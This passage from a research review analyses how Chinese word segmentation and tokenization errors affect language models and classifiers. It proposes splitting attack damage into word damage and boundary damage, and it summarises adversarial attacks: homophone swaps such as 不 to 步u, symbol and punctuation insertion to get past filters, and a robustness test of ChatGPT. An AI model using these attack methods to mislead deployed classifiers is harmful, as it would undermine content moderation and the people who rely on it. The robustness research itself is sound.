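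In an English example, Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "the number of days in a week is", and 6 of the 14 models answered wrongly. Each word is a single token, so the error produced no unfamiliar pieces. This is only one question, and the edit changed the text itself, but the result suggests that a familiar wrong token can mislead a small model even when the rest of the sentence makes the meaning obvious.

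### Training on several divisions

Wang and colleagues suggest using larger vocabularies, improving tokenization algorithms, or training on several segmentations of the same text. A larger vocabulary might include more of the correct words, but it would also contain more entries that could wrongly join characters from neighboring words.

Training on several divisions is known as subword regularization, which Kudo proposed for translation in 2018. Each time a sentence x comes up in training, the program draws a division t at random instead of always using the canonical one. Training therefore reduces

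the average, over divisions t of x, of −log P(correct output | t).

BPE-dropout is a variant of BPE that skips some merges at random during training. If it skips the merges that form 工作 and 参加 in the sea cucumber phrase, later merges can produce 海参 / 加工 / 作坊. The model would then train on both the wrong and the correct segmentation, and could learn that both mean the same thing.

It is unclear how much this would help. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3-8B on varied divisions and hardly changed its sensitivity to tokenization, but they were adapting an already trained model with English questions. Training on varied divisions from the start might work better. Even then, the tokenizer would still return 参加 when the trained model read the phrase, unless the program gave the model several divisions and averaged its answers.

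Xu and colleagues point out that the method makes the input longer and may spread the probability of a text over many token sequences. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) also predicts this spread, which would increase the computation needed to find the probability of a given string of characters. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a fixed division into tokens during training and correcting the problem when the model generates text. They note that DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some punctuation tokens in training but did not publish a comparison with a model trained without this splitting.

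Altıntaş and colleagues recommend further research on subword regularization, which deliberately increases the number of ways a model sees the same word divided in training. However, TokenMonster lost the least accuracy on average over all their tests (17%, compared with 24% for all models), and they suspect that this is because it limits that number. Both approaches could help, since a model might benefit either from seeing less variation or from practice in handling it.

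### A matched experiment

None of these studies compares the two errors on the same text. An experiment could do so by keeping the sentence, the question and the model fixed and changing only the tokens. In 多吃葡萄牙会疼, the three versions would be:

| Version | Tokens for the ambiguous string |
|---|---|
| Correct | 葡萄 / 牙 |
| Split | 葡 / 萄 / 牙 |
| Joined | 葡萄牙 |

The harm from splitting a word or joining two is a model's accuracy with the correct tokens minus its accuracy with the split or joined ones. A phrase in which the false token does not split a real word is more suitable than 海参加工作坊. The question should be one that the model cannot answer by copying from the sentence, such as whether the sentence mentions a fruit or a country.

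Each sentence also needs a control without a trap. Replacing the grapes with apples gives 多吃苹果牙会疼, where the last character of 苹果 ("apple") forms no word with 牙. If a model answers the control correctly but fails on the grape sentence however it is divided into tokens, the false word in the text causes the error, not the token.

Training complicates the comparison because it gives a model an advantage with the canonical tokenization, which in this sentence may well be the one with "Portugal". To control for this, the experimenters would need other phrases for which the correct division is canonical, or several tokenizers that divide the same phrase differently. They could also include harmless joins such as 是一个 to test whether the damage comes from crossing a boundary or from receiving a wrong word.

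Researchers would have to choose the phrases before running any model and ask native speakers to mark the word boundaries. If the choice between split and joined tokens changed the answer on a tenth of the phrases, detecting a difference of five percentage points between splitting and joining would take about 300 different phrases, seven times as many as in the hand-made Chinese set. Testing several sizes of one model family on these phrases would also show whether larger models still recover better when the phrases weren't selected because a small model failed on them.

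## Whether the moved boundary or the damaged word changes the label

An attacker who changes a character in a key word damages the word and may also make the segmenter divide the text differently. For example, replacing 服 in 舒服 ("comfortable") removes a word that counted in a review's favour, and may also move the word boundaries around it. A drop in the classifier's accuracy does not show which of these effects changed the label. A better segmenter would prevent the harm if it comes mostly from moved boundaries, but even perfect segmentation would help little if it comes mostly from losing the word.

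### Separating the two kinds of damage

Let p(x, s) be the probability that a classifier gives to the true label of a text x under the division s. The attacker turns x into x′, and the segmenter then returns s′ instead of s. A substitution leaves the number of characters unchanged, so an experimenter can also impose the old boundaries on the new text and calculate p(x′, s). The total loss then splits into two parts:

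p(x, s) − p(x′, s′) = [p(x, s) − p(x′, s)] + [p(x′, s) − p(x′, s′)].

The first bracket is the word damage, because the characters change while the boundaries stay fixed. The second is the boundary damage, because only the boundaries move. If people still divide the edited text as s, a perfect segmenter would have prevented exactly the boundary damage.

The invented sentiment classifier that adds up word weights can illustrate this. The usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−S)), converts its score S into the probability of a favourable label. Two of the examples are the earlier reviews about the comfortable room and the waiter's manner.

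The third comes from a real attack in *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The program changed a computer review that ends with 进不去 ("can't get in") by replacing 不 ("not") with 步u, where 步 has the same sound and the letter u spells out its vowel. The classifier's label changed from unfavourable, with 83% confidence, to favourable, with 61%. The edit removes "not", but it also puts 步 next to 进, and 进步 means "progress". The calculation omits the u and uses a weight of −1.0 for 不, a weight of +1.5 for 进步, and a contribution of −0.3 from the rest of the review.

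| Edit | p(x, s) | p(x′, s) | p(x′, s′) | Word damage | Boundary damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 舒服 → 舒伏 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 服务员 → 服务生 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 进不去 → 进步去 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

All three edits change the label, but for different reasons. The first only damages a word. The second substitutes 服务生, which is as neutral as the word it replaced, so the label changes only because the word boundary moves. The new segmentation splits 气质 ("manner") and, more harmfully, creates the false word 生气 ("angry"). The third edit both damages a word and moves a boundary.

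### Unknown words and the order of the steps

The boundary damage in the first row is zero because neither 舒伏 nor its two parts are in the classifier's vocabulary, so the classifier receives only unknown symbols either way. If the vocabulary contained 舒 as a word with a weight of +0.8, the split text would score −0.7, and the probability of the true label would be 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the unsplit text. The boundary damage would then be −0.15, so the segmenter's "error" would have helped. A small or negative figure therefore does not prove that segmentation is harmless in general, because the classifier may have been unable to use the damaged word however it was divided.

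The result also depends on which change comes first. If one imposes the new boundaries on the original text before changing the characters, the boundary damage is p(x, s) − p(x, s′) and the word damage is p(x, s′) − p(x′, s′). The next table gives these values for the same three edits, assuming that the classifier has no weight for 服 alone or for non-words such as 员气 and 进不.

| Original text under the new division | p(x, s′) | Boundary damage | Word damage |
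|---|---|---|---|
| 舒 / 服 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 服务 / 员气 / 质 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 进不 / 去 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

The edits and the total losses are the same as before, but most of the loss is now attributed to the other change. In the last example, either change on its own removes 不 from the classifier's input, so the loss of "not" is attributed to whichever change comes first. The false word 进步 appears only with both the new character and the new boundary, so its effect is attributed to whichever comes second.

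Both orders are valid, but they measure different effects. Changing the characters first shows how much harm a correct division of the attacked text would have prevented, which matters to a developer choosing a segmenter. Changing the boundaries first shows how much the wrong division would have hurt an undamaged text. An experimenter should report both results, since a large gap between them means that the harm came from the combination of the two changes.

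Insertions are also difficult to handle because they add a character, so the original segmentation no longer fits. When 舒服 becomes 舒*服, the experimenter can keep 舒*服 together as one unknown word and count the loss as word damage, or ignore the asterisk and keep 舒服 together, in which case there is no word damage. The experimenter has to choose the rule before the experiment, or the result will depend on a choice made afterwards.

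### WordChange and the three segmenters

Nuo, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *WordChange*, attacked an LSTM that took segmented words as input, so their edits could both move word boundaries and damage words. With up to 30 modifications allowed, average accuracy fell by 32.94 percentage points when they swapped characters and by 44.41 when they inserted symbols. That limit is generous, because in the collections that Wang and colleagues used, shopping reviews averaged about 30 words and hotel reviews about 70. An attacker could damage every word in a 30-word review, or nearly half the words in a 70-word one.

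Neither operation removes a character from the text. A classifier that only added up character weights would give a swapped text the same score as the original. The large losses therefore suggest that the LSTM depended on familiar words being intact, which supports the case against word-based input.

These results are weaker evidence that moved boundaries did the harm. Swapping the two characters of 舒服 gives the classifier an unknown word even if the segmenter keeps 服舒 together. A test that changed the characters before moving the boundaries would count all of that loss as word damage. Inserted symbols may have done more harm because they always break a word, but thirty stray symbols could also disturb an LSTM wherever they stood. Inserting the same symbols between words, where they break no word, would have shown how much of the 44.41 points came from the symbols themselves.

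The results were similar with jieba and two other open-source segmenters, THULAC and FoolNLTK, so the attack is unlikely to have exploited a peculiarity of jieba. Any further conclusion depends on where the experiment used the segmenter. The attacker may need one to choose which words to damage, and the classifier needs one to split the text into words.

If only the attacker's segmenter changed, the three tools chose equally good targets, and the comparison doesn't show how the classifier failed. If only the classifier's segmenter changed, the attack either disrupted the segmentation in all three tools or did not depend much on segmentation. If both changed together, the effect of one change could hide the effect of the other. The classifier would also need retraining for each segmenter, since a mismatch between training and testing hurts performance even without an attack.

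The comparison does not measure boundary damage on any of these readings. All three segmenters would probably split a word with a symbol in the middle, so we would expect similar results whether or not the split mattered. Measuring the damage would require a comparison with a segmentation that the edit did not disturb.

### Filtering out the symbols

Nuo and colleagues guess that one commercial service filtered out inserted symbols. Such a filter would restore both the original characters and the original word boundaries, so it would defeat the attack whether the moved boundary or the damaged word had changed the label. It would not undo character swaps.

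The guess is plausible, but a service might also resist stray symbols because it reads single characters or because its developers trained it on messages that contained many such symbols. If the service reports its confidence, the guess can be tested by submitting the same text with and without the symbols. A filter would produce identical scores, whereas a classifier that had only learned to tolerate symbols would almost certainly give slightly different ones.

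An attacker can get around a filter by inserting punctuation, because the filter cannot simply delete all of it without removing marks that keep real words apart. Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Chinese adversarial text generation method based on punctuation insertion*, choose where to insert ordinary punctuation partly by part of speech. They report a much higher success rate than earlier methods against LSTM and BERT classifiers trained on two real datasets, with a semantic similarity of up to 97% between the original and altered texts.

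The similarity figure comes from an automatic measure, not from human judgement. Adding a comma leaves every character of the text in place, so the measure may hardly change even if the comma makes a sentence harder to read. A standard Chinese BERT takes characters as input, so the success against BERT cannot have come from misleading a word segmenter. Punctuation between two characters might still keep the network from combining them into a word, but it might also affect the label in some other way.

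### Segmenters as the attacker's tool

Since about 2020, most attacks have targeted BERT and similar models that read characters. These studies still use segmenters, but usually as part of the attack. Liu and colleagues, who adapted English attacks to Chinese, segment the text with jieba so that they replace whole words. They rank the words by replacing each with an unknown symbol and measuring how far the classifier's confidence in the original label falls. They then replace words in order of importance until the label changes.

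Ranking words by removing them one at a time measures something close to word damage, so it directs the attack to places where word damage will be large, not to places where a new character would form a false word with its neighbour. Results from such attacks therefore provide little evidence of how much harm an attacker could do by aiming at boundaries.

The attack combined four kinds of replacement and changed the label of 87.5% of the shopping reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, while altering 31.7% of the text. Liu and colleagues also found that replacing 不 often turned an unfavourable label into a favourable one. In one review they changed 不好 ("not good") to 部好, where 部 means "department" and sounds the same as 不. Together with one other replacement in the sentence, this moved the classifier from 99% confidence in an unfavourable label to 89% confidence in a favourable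 one. 不 is a word by itself here and 部好 is not a word, so the edit removed "not" and left "good" in place without creating an obvious false word that could explain the change.

An attacker can also work without a segmenter. *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces* describes a program that chooses both its targets and its replacements from 60,000 learned pieces. Of these, 9% are single characters, 44% have two characters and the rest are longer. The paper compares this program with replacing single characters and with replacing words found by jieba. The classifiers were all standard character-based BERTs, and each test used 200 texts. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

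| Task | Before the attack | Characters replaced | jieba words replaced | Pieces replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App descriptions, 119 classes | 60.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Weibo posts, 8 emotions | 92.0 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| News, 12 classes | 93.5 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 18.5 |
| Court decisions, 34 classes | 93.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 |

The attacker's choice of unit made little difference to the damage, except perhaps on the Weibo posts. The choice mattered more to readers, who found the piece replacements slightly more fluent and agreed with their labels slightly more often. This suggests a different interpretation of the similar results in *WordChange*. An attacker who tries many replacements and keeps the most damaging one can succeed with almost any segmentation, so the choice of segmenter may not matter much even when the classifier also uses one.

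The attack by Wang and colleagues allows a small comparison of replacement with and without inserted letters. Against BERT, replacing characters with others of the same sound succeeded on 34.1% of shopping reviews. Adding letters that spell out part of the sound, as in 步u, raised this to 35.3%, and the gains on three other datasets were also between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points. The letters reduced the share of text the attack changed by about two to five points, but most of its success came without them. The test does not show how many of the successful replacements formed a false word, as 步 did with 进.

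### ChatGPT under nine attacks

The same uncertainty affects tests on large language models. In *中文对抗攻击下的ChatGPT鲁棒性评估* ("An evaluation of ChatGPT's robustness under Chinese adversarial attacks"), Zhang et al. (2025) altered news items and opinions with nine established Chinese methods and asked ChatGPT to classify them. The most successful method changed ChatGPT's answer in more than 40% of cases. ChatGPT did nearly 20% better than a Chinese BERT on a robustness score that Zhang et al. devised from the success rates.

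All nine methods choose their targets by word importance, so they too search for word damage. Such damage can change a label without causing a segmentation error. In one example from the paper, replacing 价格便宜 ("the price is low") with the synonym 价廉 ("inexpensive") changed a conventional neural classifier's label from favourable to unfavourable. The new text contains no misspelling, and a segmenter could divide it perfectly. This example did not involve ChatGPT.

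The result shows that ChatGPT's greater size had not made it immune to deliberately chosen edits. Random edits are much less harmful. *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* (2023) reports a test that replaced characters with ones that looked or sounded similar, at a rate of 5%. A language model's accuracy on Chinese sentiment fell from 85.2% to 84.8% without worked examples in the prompt, and from 88.9% to 88.1% with a few. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures and amounts of editing, but it matches what Wang and Li found for BERT. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested in both studies, so the 40% should not be taken as an estimate for a current model.

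### The nearest measurements

No published study appears to report word damage and boundary damage separately for a Chinese attack, though several studies measure one of them or something close to it.

Zheng and colleagues divided unchanged text into single characters, which lowered Qwen's score on Chinese exam questions by 3.6 points. This drop estimates p(x, s) − p(x, s′), averaged over texts, for that division. Si and colleagues replaced 37.5% of the characters in news titles, and the accuracy of a character-based model fell from 64.1% to 25.2%, though the model had no explicit boundaries to move. These results don't establish that damaged characters matter far more than moved boundaries, because the models, the tasks and the amount of change all differ, and Zheng and colleagues did not choose their division to create false words.

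Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, come closer by making both kinds of change to the same English programming prompts. In one condition they kept the text but chose a different valid tokenization at random, and in the other they added typos and tokenized the result as usual. They measured how far each change moved the internal vector at the prompt's last token, at successive stages of training OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. In both conditions, the average shift settled in most layers during training but grew in the last layer.

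The typo condition both damages words and moves boundaries, while the retokenization condition only moves boundaries, so subtracting the retokenization effect from the typo effect could in principle isolate the effect of the damaged words. But each retokenized prompt would need to be divided as its own typos would have divided it, and Jain and colleagues chose the divisions independently of the typos. They also measured internal vectors here, which can change a lot without changing the answer.

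English experiments on noise suggest that how text is divided into tokens is an important cause, but not the only one. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared changing random characters with deleting random words. At the same rate, changing characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much. For nine models that turn sentences into vectors, the share of the original score remaining at noise rate ε was close to e^(−kε), with k about 1.5 for deleted words and between 5.7 and 8.7 for changed characters. At a rate of 10%, about 86% of the score remains after deleting words, but only 42% to 57% after changing characters.

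The rates aren't directly comparable, because changing each letter with a probability of 10% damages about 41% of five-letter words, whereas deleting words at that rate removes only 10% of them. By the same formula, deleting 41% of the words would leave about 54% of the score. So a wrong letter in a word seems to lower these models' scores about as much as deleting the word. The tokenizer is probably a large part of the reason, because a model that read single characters was affected much less, despite having the same training objective. But Tao and colleagues also found that removing a content word changed a model's vector more than respelling one did, even when both edits changed the tokens by the same amount. Loss of meaning therefore does some harm that the change in tokens doesn't explain.

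Li and Hao's masking test is the nearest Chinese equivalent, as it checks whether a false word affects a character-based classifier. But it starts from sentences in which the real word is intact, so it can't compare the false word's effect with that of a damaged word.

### An experiment that would separate them

A direct experiment needs a word-based classifier and a set of texts that it classifies correctly. An attacker makes one substitution in each text, and native speakers confirm the label and mark the word boundaries in the edited text. The experimenters then run the classifier on the original and edited characters, each with the old and new boundaries, and report the effect of each change both when the characters change first and when the boundaries do. They should also measure the share of successful attacks that fail when the old boundaries are restored. With about 385 successful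 attacks on independent texts, they could estimate that share to within five percentage points.

Repeating the test with a network like the one Meng and colleagues built could reduce the trouble with unknown words. Such a network keeps word boundaries but calculates each word's vector from its characters, so it can give 舒伏 a vector that still reflects 舒. If the damage from moving the boundary is larger with this network, unknown words made it look smaller in the original test.

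A character-based classifier doesn't divide text into words, so the experimenters would have no division to restore and would have to vary the replacement character instead. In 进不去, replacing 不 with either 步 or 部, which both sound like it, would remove the "not", but only 步 forms a word with 进. The difference between the two results is an estimate of what the false word adds. Each character also brings its own associations, as the surname 庾 did in Wang and Li's attack, so the experiment would need several neutral replacements for each false word. For a subword model, the experimenters could supply the tokens directly, but only where the vocabulary contains the words they want to keep whole. They could probably restore 气质 in the waiter's review, but not 舒伏.

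Restoring the boundaries after an attack would still overstate the protection that a perfect segmenter gives, because the attacker chose those edits for a classifier whose boundaries could move. A last test should therefore hold the boundaries fixed while the attacker searches again. Moving boundaries was a real advantage if the attacker now needs many more edits, but the attacker can do without it if one or two replacements still suffice.
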